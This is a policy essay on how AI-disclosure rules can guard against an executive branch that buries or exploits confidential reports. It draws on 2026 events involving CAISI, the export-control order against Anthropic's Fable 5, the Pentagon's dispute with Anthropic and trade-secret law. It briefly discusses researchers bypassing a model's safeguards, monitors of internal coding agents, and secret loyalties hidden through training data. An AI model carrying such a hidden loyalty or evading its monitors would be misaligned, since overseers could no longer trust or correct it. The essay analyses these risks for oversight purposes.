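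Finally, officials can use a report to favour a rival. They might pass on the trade secrets in it, and publishing the full report would make this worse by giving the secrets to every competitor. They might also hold one company to a stricter standard than another. Publishing a company's report would not reveal this favouritism, because the report doesn't cover how officials treated other companies. To reveal it, the government would have to publish its criteria and decisions.

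### The testing centre that stopped publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main federal body that tests advanced AI models, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Companies voluntarily give it early access to their models. No statute sets out its responsibilities, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the government or at the companies has to listen to it.

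*‘It feels like early COVID’*, Gold's August 2026 report for CNN, put the centre's staff at roughly 30 and its yearly funding below $15 million. Congress provides $10 million of that, and most of the rest is a loan from a government technology fund. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer.

CAISI used to publish evaluations, including one in September 2025 that described shortcomings and risks in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and one of another DeepSeek model on May 1, 2026. An American administration has little reason to hide a Chinese company's flaws, so these evaluations are weak evidence that CAISI could ever have published something embarrassing to the president.

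By then the White House was already intervening. In April it removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that he was removed partly because the administration disliked that company. On May 5 the centre announced that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release. According to Gold's sources, it deleted the announcement a few days later at the request of the White House, which said the notice would conflict with a coming executive order. The centre was also told to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings.

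The most important instruction for disclosure came in June, when officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed reporting by the Wall Street Journal. They included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works for the president. The centre would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That is a serious reason to withhold some findings, but a weaker reason to pause the reports altogether, since the centre could have redacted the dangerous passages.

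Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" because open findings help other researchers and companies. His source for the instruction was the Wall Street Journal article. This suggests that the White House had not told him about it directly.

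The White House also did not publish the testing framework it showed to selected companies in early August. That month, members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped. Representative Ro Khanna also wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the centre's lack of a permanent director.

On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the centre. The White House said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI.

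The request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office became public in November, when two former government officials described it to the Associated Press. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

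Other people quoted there thought being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Britain offers some support for this view. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer considers the institute more influential within its government than CAISI is. Closeness to the prime minister has not kept the institute's findings from the public. The documents that AI companies publish with new models list vulnerabilities the institute found. Transformer checked these documents for three recent American models and found several vulnerabilities identified by the British institute and none identified by CAISI.

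CAISI still does badly on the five questions. Congress provides most of its money, but the White House can remove its director, has already stopped its publications and is taking over supervision of its senior staff. There is no evidence that officials silenced it to hide an abuse of power, but they could do so without any new powers. A company that sends the centre a confidential report should assume that the White House can read it and keep it from everyone else.

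A bill in the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but a president could still silence it unless the law also required it to publish.

### Dean Ball's warning about classified testing

Some officials would rather route the testing through the NSA, which already works with the centre. Others told Gold that only CAISI has the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

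Dean Ball, who had argued in TIME for telling the public about major new capabilities, later worked as a White House adviser and then joined OpenAI. Richmond's *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* reports his objection, made on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the executive order's testing programme would be mostly classified and run by the intelligence community. Ball said this could lead to the government controlling access to frontier models, with "very scary outcomes from a civil liberties perspective". He said he would have the same concern under a president of either party, and estimated that about 15 people were improvising the policy without knowing much about AI.

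The intelligence agencies and the military also want to use the models they test, so they would be both regulator and customer. That makes it easier for the executive to exploit a capability, because the officials who first learn that a model is good at surveillance may work for an agency that conducts surveillance. Classification also makes it easier to bury a report, because it can prohibit everyone who sees the results from publishing them, possibly including the staff of the company that made the model.

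OpenAI has a commercial interest in wide access to its models, so Ball is not a neutral observer. Ball also mentioned evidence on the other side. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly respected Anthropic's ban on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, even while the department was fighting the company over the ban.

### The export-control order of June 2026

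On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either version. American export controls cover sharing sensitive technology with foreigners inside the country as well as sending it abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both versions for everyone.

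Officials had received information from several sources. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks to test Fable's safeguards. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had also told officials the release date several times without hearing an objection. The Miami Herald reported that a person close to the company said the government had approved the release.

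Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, supplied the report that set off the order. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) says Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Jassy told Bessent that day, but added that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models were a concern. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Axios did not name them, so readers cannot tell whether any of them competed with Anthropic.

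The NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before the release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan relay. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that were to get access to Mythos. The administration approved it, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off a telecoms company quickly when the government asked. Anthropic's disclosures had therefore helped damage officials' trust in it before Amazon called.

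On June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models. According to a company source, they gave no details of the threat. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter also lacked specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

The government justified the order by citing both the model's risks and the company's attitude. A senior official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Anthropic had responded recklessly to the problem and lost the administration's trust. Another source said the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or paused access. People close to the company deny that it ever refused to fix anything. In July, Jeffrey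 Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. When members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. No other department had reviewed the order, and Kessler said none had to.

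CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but Transformer found little sign that its results had influenced the decision. The public could not check, because the centre had stopped publishing, and knows CAISI's opinion only through the company. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This may well be true, but CAISI's silence, which Anthropic's critics might have used to hide an unfavourable finding, also meant that a favourable one was not published under the government's name.

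Publishing the evidence would probably have helped. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, and she thought the government's reaction was far out of line with the report's contents. Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable do. Several less capable models found the same software flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. With the report, outsiders could have run similar checks within days, although the exact method of bypassing the safeguards might have had to stay private until Anthropic had blocked it.

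The documented facts do not establish that the order was a punishment. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding at the time. The suspicion rests on the administration's existing quarrel with the company and on how quickly officials acted. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", but his objection concerns the government's authority rather than its motive.

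The evidence that officials were favouring a rival is also weak. An official said that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level, and around the same time the White House asked OpenAI to limit its own most advanced model to approved partners. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained more generally that major policies were increasingly taking the form of private letters to single companies instead of open rules that applied to everyone. When the letters are private, outsiders can't check whether officials treat rival companies alike.

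The government lifted the controls on June 30. According to DW's summary of his letter, Lutnick tied the decision to Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to the government. He could reimpose the controls if the company broke them. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to its strongest models and advance copies of its reports on misuse. The executive therefore ended up receiving more confidential information than before. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the supposedly voluntary route in the executive order.

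### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic grew out of a $200 million contract that the company signed with the Defense Department in July 2025. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use its AI, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed in early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label no American company had received before. The designation barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The administration also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

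President Trump said Anthropic had made a "disastrous mistake" by trying to make the department follow company policy, and that this put American lives at risk. A Pentagon official said the military issues only lawful orders. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for what it had said about the ethical use of its technology, according to JURIST's *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI* (2026).

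This allegation of retaliation has had mixed results in court, because the department relied on two separate legal powers. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on one of them. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security and left the department free to choose another supplier.

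On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider it a national-security risk to keep building Claude into its systems, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). So one court has found retaliation, while another has accepted the government's reasons under a different law. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

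Arguing in public did not protect Anthropic from the designation, but it let outsiders judge the government's reasons. They could see, for example, that the White House kept working closely with Anthropic after the Pentagon had labelled it a danger, which Gold calls a "confusing double standard". A company that reported a similar disagreement only to a regulator inside the executive could face the same punishment without the public knowing.

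A defence spending bill for next year would bar the government from labelling an American company a supply-chain risk because it declined contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). A disclosure law could give the same protection to companies that file or publish the reports it requires.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

An executive that never receives a report can still demand the information behind it. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how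 it designs its models.

These demands look less like retaliation than the Pentagon's designation does. The FTC is using its ordinary power over unfair and deceptive practices. It also subpoenaed OpenAI, and it said people at other AI companies had received demands for testimony. Regulators also have good reason to ask about safety after a year of serious accidents.

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will, and the commission already supplies a co-chair of the White House task force on AI. The documents the FTC has requested overlap with what a disclosure rule would collect. Even if a law sent reports on safeguards and incidents only to courts and legislators, the president's officials might still obtain much of the same material by subpoena, unless a court found the demand retaliatory. Publishing the reports would not prevent that either. A company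 could at least disclose that it had received a demand and which subjects it covered, so the other recipients would know what the executive was looking for.

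## Deciding which facts can be published

An abusive executive can bury a confidential report or exploit it, so a disclosure rule should make public as much as it safely can. A drafter has to decide this fact by fact, because one report on an AI model can include a sentence that every legislator should read and a paragraph that would help someone steal the model. It helps to ask of each item:

- What harm would publication do, and who would do it?
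- What harm would secrecy do if the executive read the report and nobody else did?
- Would a coarser version of the fact keep most of the benefit?

When companies decide whether to publish a fact, they usually compare publishing it with keeping it secret from everyone outside the company. If the executive branch is the suspected abuser, they should compare publishing it with a situation in which the executive's officials know the fact but rivals, criminals, legislators and voters do not.

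*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) reports that sceptics of openness have variously argued that it harms innovation, trade secrets, privacy, the security of AI systems, national defence and public safety. A company that objects to publishing something should have to name the harm it fears, because different harms need different remedies. Removing names protects privacy, and rounding a number may be enough to protect a business plan, but neither makes instructions for building a weapon safe to publish.

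Publishing a less detailed version of a fact works when the harm and the benefit come from different parts of it. For example, a company can disclose that its model is good at hacking, which is mainly what a legislator needs to know, without revealing the methods a competitor would want to learn. Delaying publication works when the danger fades, as it does once a company has repaired a software flaw. The delay should end on a fixed date, because otherwise an official can keep extending it. Some facts should go only to recipients who will keep them confidential, and a few, such as the names of staff who refused an order, are better left out of reports.

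### Four categories of information

Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed list of what developers could disclose about the models they use internally, with 15 example questions in four categories.

| Category | What a developer would disclose | Risks | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on a few public tests of AI research skill; the share of internal computing work that internal models do; broad differences in ability, such as a jump in hacking | Reveals research strategy; speeds up a race; repeated testing is a burden | A short delay; normalised or summarised figures; exact figures only to regulators or under a confidentiality agreement; new scores at major updates or every 90 days |
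| Usage | The kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Reveals workflows and new uses; attracts bad press and scrutiny | A public summary; details of workflows and autonomy to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | The safeguards in place; how the company has tried to defeat them; scores on tests of misalignment and of how easily humans can monitor the model | Exposes weak points; embarrasses the company | A redacted or general public account; full documents through secure channels |
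| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond; how it reviews its practices; who has access | Embarrasses the company; discourages it from examining itself closely; lets it excuse its practices by pointing to laxer rivals | A public summary; confidential outside reviews |

Charnock and colleagues would start with the planned responses to worrying behaviour, the broad differences in ability, the safeguards, and the share of changes that a human reviews. They think these four offer a large benefit and place little burden on companies. They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly.

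The list needs some changes before it can protect against a government. It was written for honest regulators, and its remedies often involve sending them the sensitive information. None of the 15 questions covers what governments do with the models, and the one about access is meant to cover employees. Charnock and colleagues also let companies decide, for now, what to publish and what to keep private, and a company under pressure from the White House might decide badly.

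Outsiders will struggle to verify a report without access to the models. Publication helps a little, because employees can contradict a public statement they know is false, but they may never see a confidential one.

### New capabilities and computing power

A developer should publish the existence of a dangerous new capability, as Ball and Kokotajlo proposed, so that senior officials are not the only outsiders who know about it. The announcement also shows thieves which company to target, so it should give only the field, a rough level of skill and the date when the company first observed the capability. The training method, the prompts and any software flaws the model found can stay private. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed a large jump in its Mythos model's hacking ability before releasing the model, so a company can make such an announcement about an unreleased model.

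The company may need a few days to warn the makers of vulnerable software, and a fixed deadline can allow for that. No agency should be able to extend the deadline, because an intelligence agency that wanted the capability for itself could always find a reason to ask for more time.

The share of computing power that a company uses internally is a harder case. A rising share can be an early sign that the company is automating its own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of that process and discusses how sensitive each one is. It rates the sensitivity of the distribution of computing power as "high", because it reveals both a company's resources and its productivity. It rates the share of research spending that goes to computing as "moderate", and staff surveys about productivity as "low".

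How a measure is defined also affects how informative it is. Charnock and colleagues would measure the share of a company's internal computing work done by its internally deployed models. They count public models that do sensitive internal work as internally deployed, so the figure could stay near 100% whatever the company did. Chan and colleagues compare internal use with the computing power used to serve customers, which seems more informative.

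A company can publish an index that shows growth in the share of its computing power used internally, without revealing the share itself. If the share rises from 20% to 35% in a year, an index that starts at 100 rises to 175. But a company that already used 80% of its computing power internally could report a flat index and look unremarkable, so companies should also publish a broad band for the share, such as "under a quarter" or "a quarter to a half".

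A reader can learn more from the two numbers together than from either alone. If the index reaches 175 as the company moves from the lowest band to the next, the reader can work out that the share began between about 14% and 25%. That range is probably still vague enough to publish, but the example shows why a drafter has to check items in combination as well as one by one.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect sensitive measures confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Totals would not show which company had changed course, and they would be reliable only if an agency compiled them honestly. Because there are so few frontier developers, each company could also subtract its own figure and learn a lot about the others. It would be better to publish each company's band and index and send the exact share to a recipient outside the executive.

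### Weights and safeguards

Model weights should stay secret. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it to remove its safeguards and make more copies, and the company cannot take the weights back. Some developers release weights by choice, but there is little reason for a disclosure rule to force others to. A legislator would learn almost nothing from them. Weights should be left out of confidential reports too, because an executive that received them would have the model itself.

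A company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights instead. This is a short string of characters, calculated from the weights, that changes if anyone alters them. An auditor could use it to check whether the model running in a ministry is the one the company tested. The fingerprint would not show what someone had changed, and the ministry would have to allow the check.

For monitoring, the rule should make some information public and reserve the rest for regulators. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations by users or by the model. A company can usually describe how it trains a model to behave well without exposing a weak point, but describing exactly which filter monitors which activity is more dangerous. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction for lists of what AI systems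 may do without human approval. A company reveals little by stating that its AI systems cannot change production code on their own, but the full list of permissions could reveal how its security works.

The public can learn that a company monitors internal use of its models, roughly how much of that use the monitoring covers, whether outsiders have tried to defeat it, and whether the company has fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI has already published an account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. The company should share the design of its filters and any unrepaired flaws only with skilled outside testers. Government agencies should not automatically receive these details, because an executive branch that wants a model without safeguards is one of the possible attackers. This restriction has a real drawback, because government testers have found serious flaws in companies' filters.

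Companies can publish the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues see minimal downside in disclosing this share and the method of review. They would consider keeping the number of defects private, because it could reveal gaps in oversight. The share reviewed is relevant to abuse as well as accidents, since someone could more easily slip a secret loyalty into a change that nobody reads. The rule should define "review", because companies could otherwise count a quick glance as a detailed check.

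### Behavioural rules and government access

The rules for how a model should behave should be published in full. A summary would lose most of the benefit, because an abuse of power could depend on a single clause, such as the one defining whom the model obeys when an order conflicts with the law. Publication does the company little harm, since these rules reveal much less than its training methods do. Narrow exceptions make sense where the text lists dangerous chemicals or explains how the model recognises an attack.

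A company's published rules may cover only the public version of its model. The company should have to list every version with different rules, including those for soldiers and intelligence agencies, and publish each version's rules on obedience, legality and surveillance of citizens. Officials may object that an enemy could exploit a military model's rules, which is a good reason to hide how the model identifies a target but a poor reason to hide whether it will help with an illegal order.

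Engineers and soldiers can compare a model's published rules with what it does. Publishing the rules doesn't prove that the model follows them, though, and whoever controls the model can change them in a crisis.

The company should also tell the public which government agencies have early access to which models, the date and general purpose of that access, and whether the agency's version has fewer safeguards. Foreign spies would learn from this which agencies to target. A precise purpose could also expose an operation, but a general one, such as "testing for hacking ability", avoids most of that risk. If even an agency's name would expose an operation, the company could publish the number of agencies and give the names to a recipient outside the executive branch.

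California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, but giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. An intelligence agency could therefore have access to an unreleased model for months, officially to evaluate it, without triggering a public report.

The duty to publish should fall on the company, not the agency, because the White House can have an agency's notice deleted, as it did with the federal testing centre's announcement in May 2026.

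### The case for opening almost everything

A list of publishable facts works only if its drafter can tell in advance which facts will matter. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, instead proposes "total research transparency," which would open nearly all frontier AI research to everyone and list the exceptions. The plan is part of a proposed deal in which the United States and China would regulate AI development together and could each see what the other is doing.

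Companies would do their research in special data centres, which would keep their records in three databases:

- An opaque internal database holds the model weights, the numbers that the model computes as it runs, some of the training data and some technical settings. No human can look inside it, including the company's own researchers.
- A transparent internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. The public cannot browse it directly but can request information from it.
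- A public database records everything that goes in or out, including the public's requests.

Information could leave the data centre at only about one megabyte per second, a limit meant to protect the weights. At that speed, even a thief with the whole connection would need more than 11 days to take out one terabyte of weights. An auction would decide who could use the connection, and whatever the winners took out would also go into the free public database. Code and research notes are much smaller than weights, so almost all algorithms would become public immediately. Members of the public could also buy computing time inside the data centres and run experiments on unfinished models.

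The AI Futures Project expects public monitoring of AI training to expose secret loyalties. American and Chinese monitors would track every step in training a frontier model, and the results would be public. If a company or a president had a model trained to serve them secretly, rival companies and foreign researchers could trace this in the published results. Under the group's weaker alternative, "filtered transparency", researchers and auditors work inside a secured site. Only partly redacted reports, model weights bound for the data centres that run the finished models, and the researchers themselves can leave the site. Outsiders would depend on the auditors to notice a secret loyalty and report it. An overworked auditor might miss a hidden political bias, and one who shared the bias might ignore it.

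The group thinks total transparency would practically end the threat unless the two governments colluded. That seems too confident, because the opaque database would hold some of the training data, and someone could hide a loyalty there.

Open research is also meant to expose corrupt regulators. When a regulator restricts a company's model and the company complains of a vendetta, outsiders often cannot tell who is right. That happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. If the research were open, judges and journalists could examine the same evidence and check whether the regulator had treated rival companies alike.

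The obvious drawback of transparency is that other projects, including covert ones, would learn the algorithms. The AI Futures Project estimates that about 67% of algorithmic advances would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency, and 14% under "algorithmic security", in which researchers stay inside the secure site and cannot send information out. The group calls these guesses very rough and says its members are not security experts.

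If the guesses are about right, opening research to everyone leaks only 20 percentage points more than filtering it, because researchers who go home take ideas with them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* partly supports this reasoning. It identifies 44 ways of attacking these insights and finds that the higher levels of protection would substantially restrict ordinary research. RAND explains that algorithmic insights, unlike weights, also exist in documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. But RAND thinks they can be protected to some degree, and warns that a leak could save an adversary years of work. The percentages also leave out timing, and an idea that leaks after two years helps a rival much less than one published immediately.

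The AI Futures Project admits that the plan has other drawbacks. Companies might avoid safety research that could make them look bad, because they could no longer hide the results. Leading companies and large parts of the American executive branch would probably oppose the plan. Opposition from the executive branch is a serious problem when that branch is the suspected abuser, because the plan relies on governments to run the monitoring. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between governments over what the transparency reveals.

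Cotra, who works at METR, replied on the blog Planned Obsolescence that total transparency "sounds really nice" but is "a very tall order", because it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of America's lead over China. Cotra expects the world will have to settle for something more limited, built on outside auditing.

In her reply, Cotra also identifies a weakness in any rule that lists facts in advance. METR has had to justify each question to companies by linking it to a particular risk, so it could not ask them to describe their training in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared this to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door. A drafter working now probably can't achieve total transparency, but can let the people who receive confidential disclosures ask open questions and add items to the public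 list when the answers reveal something important.

### Trade secrets and the Constitution

Companies will claim that many of these items are trade secrets. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains that a trade secret is information that a company has kept from competitors and that is valuable because they don't know it. A precise recipe qualifies more easily than a general description, so publishing a less detailed version of a fact is often legally safer as well.

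The main constitutional limit on disclosure in the United States comes from the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides in order to get permission to sell the products. The Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay compensation if it takes them. Whether disclosure was a taking depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could be a taking. After 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency could disclose certain data and submitted them anyway in return for permission to sell, so disclosing those data was not a taking.

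Drafters should state what will become public, including any release rule, before companies hand over their information. If a law guarantees secrecy and the files are later made public, companies may claim compensation.

*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019) concerns information the government already holds. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information, but lower courts had long required evidence that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

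An agency could therefore withhold an AI company's report even if releasing it would do the company little damage. The agency also gives the assurance of privacy, so a captured agency could promise secrecy and later cite that promise to justify withholding the report. A drafter who wants a fact to be public should write a publication requirement into the statute and not rely on someone requesting the fact later.

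Courts are now considering how much information a state can make AI companies publish. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. Hattingh notes that the law has no exception for trade secrets, though it exempts models used for national security, military or defence purposes. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025 and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

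In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI's property claim was too abstract. The law firm Jones Walker cautions in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that the judge did not rule the law constitutional and found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The appeals court heard xAI's arguments on November 18 but had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

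xAI argues both that California is taking its property outright and that the regulation goes too far. On the second claim, courts weigh the economic damage, the purpose of the law and what the company could reasonably have expected. Hattingh doubts that either claim will succeed, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI have already published summaries. But Hattingh accepts that disclosure to a regulator might serve some of the public interest just as well. That argument is much weaker if the regulator's superiors may be the abusers. A legislature that wants publication as a check on government should put that purpose in the law and explain why a confidential report would not achieve it. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief, which defends California's law, makes a related point when it argues that people need this information as citizens as well as consumers.

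xAI also argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. A ruling by the same appeals court on California's climate laws suggests that judges may uphold only part of a disclosure law. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court let California require reports on emissions from companies' own operations and purchased energy. It temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. AI is a different subject, but a drafter might reasonably put measured facts and predictions of risk in separate clauses, so that one can survive without the other.

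### Redactions under SB 53

Hattingh expects SB 53 to be safer from such challenges than AB 2013, because SB 53 deals with mass deaths and billion-dollar damage and lets companies leave out trade secrets. That permission is also a weakness, because developers might use trade secrets to avoid accountability, as Hattingh (2025) warned in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*.

The California Legislature's text lets a developer redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

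It is still unclear how fully a company has to justify what it removes. Martinez (2025) points out that the clause mentions only the developer's own trade secrets. A company that wants to remove a supplier's secrets would have to argue that another law requires it, and may not know which justifications are good enough. Martinez also notes that confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law compels, but probably not ones it merely permits. Requiring publication therefore protects companies from their business partners as well as informing the public.

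A narrower redaction clause may be possible. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes that companies publish, with each model, a summary of its tests and their results. It mentions redacting this summary only to protect public safety or the safety and security of the model.

If the executive is the abuser, the most worrying grounds for redaction are national security and federal law. An official could tell a company that a passage about an agency's access to its model is sensitive, and the company could remove it and cite national security without telling readers that the government had asked. A better clause would require the company to disclose whether it or a government proposed each redaction, and to name the government body if the law allows. It would also require the company to publish the number of redactions made on each ground. Readers could then see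 a sudden rise in redactions requested by the White House, even if the passages stayed secret.

Keeping the full text lets a later reader check whether the redactions were honest. The duty to keep it lasts five years, which is longer than one presidential term but shorter than two, so a re-elected president could still be in office when it ends. The clause also does not specify who may inspect the text. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect that something was missing. A drafter could extend the period to ten years and give a named recipient outside the executive the right to compare the full and redacted versions without suing.

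## Weighing the evidence from other regulated industries

No AI disclosure rule has yet been tested under an abusive government, so anyone drafting one has to rely on evidence from other industries. Banking, workplace safety, aviation, chemicals and internet services have all involved a choice between confidential disclosure to officials and public disclosure. In some of these industries, the choice changed on a known date, so researchers can compare outcomes before and after.

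In most of these industries the suspected wrongdoer was a company, and the regulator was at worst lax or overcautious. The exception is internet companies' published figures on government demands for user data, which disclose the government's own conduct.

### Bank regulators after 1989

American bank regulators have issued formal orders to badly run banks since 1966, such as orders to raise more capital. For two decades they generally kept the orders secret. In 1985 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, proposed publishing them. Banks warned of runs, and only 57 of the 768 letters the FDIC received supported the idea. After a wave of failures among savings and loan associations, Congress required regulators to publish the orders in August 1989.

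Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, found that regulators then issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on signals that the public could also see. In an early draft, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (2019), they explain how they identified orders that had been secret. When one of these orders ended after August 1989, the regulator had to publish the document ending it, which gave the bank's name and the order's original date. The draft covers 1,105 banks that received a first order between 1985 and 1997, and 920 similar banks that received none.

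Their model estimates how likely a bank with no order so far is to receive one in the next quarter, given its size, capital, profits and bad loans. That likelihood was about five times as high after the law. Bad loans, which appear in banks' published accounts, also mattered more. Before the law, a bank at the 75th percentile for bad loans was 1.27 times as likely to receive an order as one at the 25th, and afterwards it was 1.81 times as likely. In a 2020 draft summarised by Chicago Booth, Tomy's business school, the ratio also rose, but by half as much, from 1.48 to 1.75.

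The fivefold increase probably overstates the effect of publicity. The savings and loan crisis would have produced more orders anyway, and the same law gave regulators more power. The sample also misses any secret order that ended before August 1989, so it undercounts orders from the earlier period. Kleymenova and Tomy got similar results when they left out the years just after the law, but they say they cannot completely rule out the effect of the regulators' extra resources.

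A comparison between counties is more convincing because a national crisis does not obviously explain it. In the 2020 draft, regulators became 40% more likely to issue orders in places with higher news circulation and intervened there 31% faster, which suggests that they cared about public attention.

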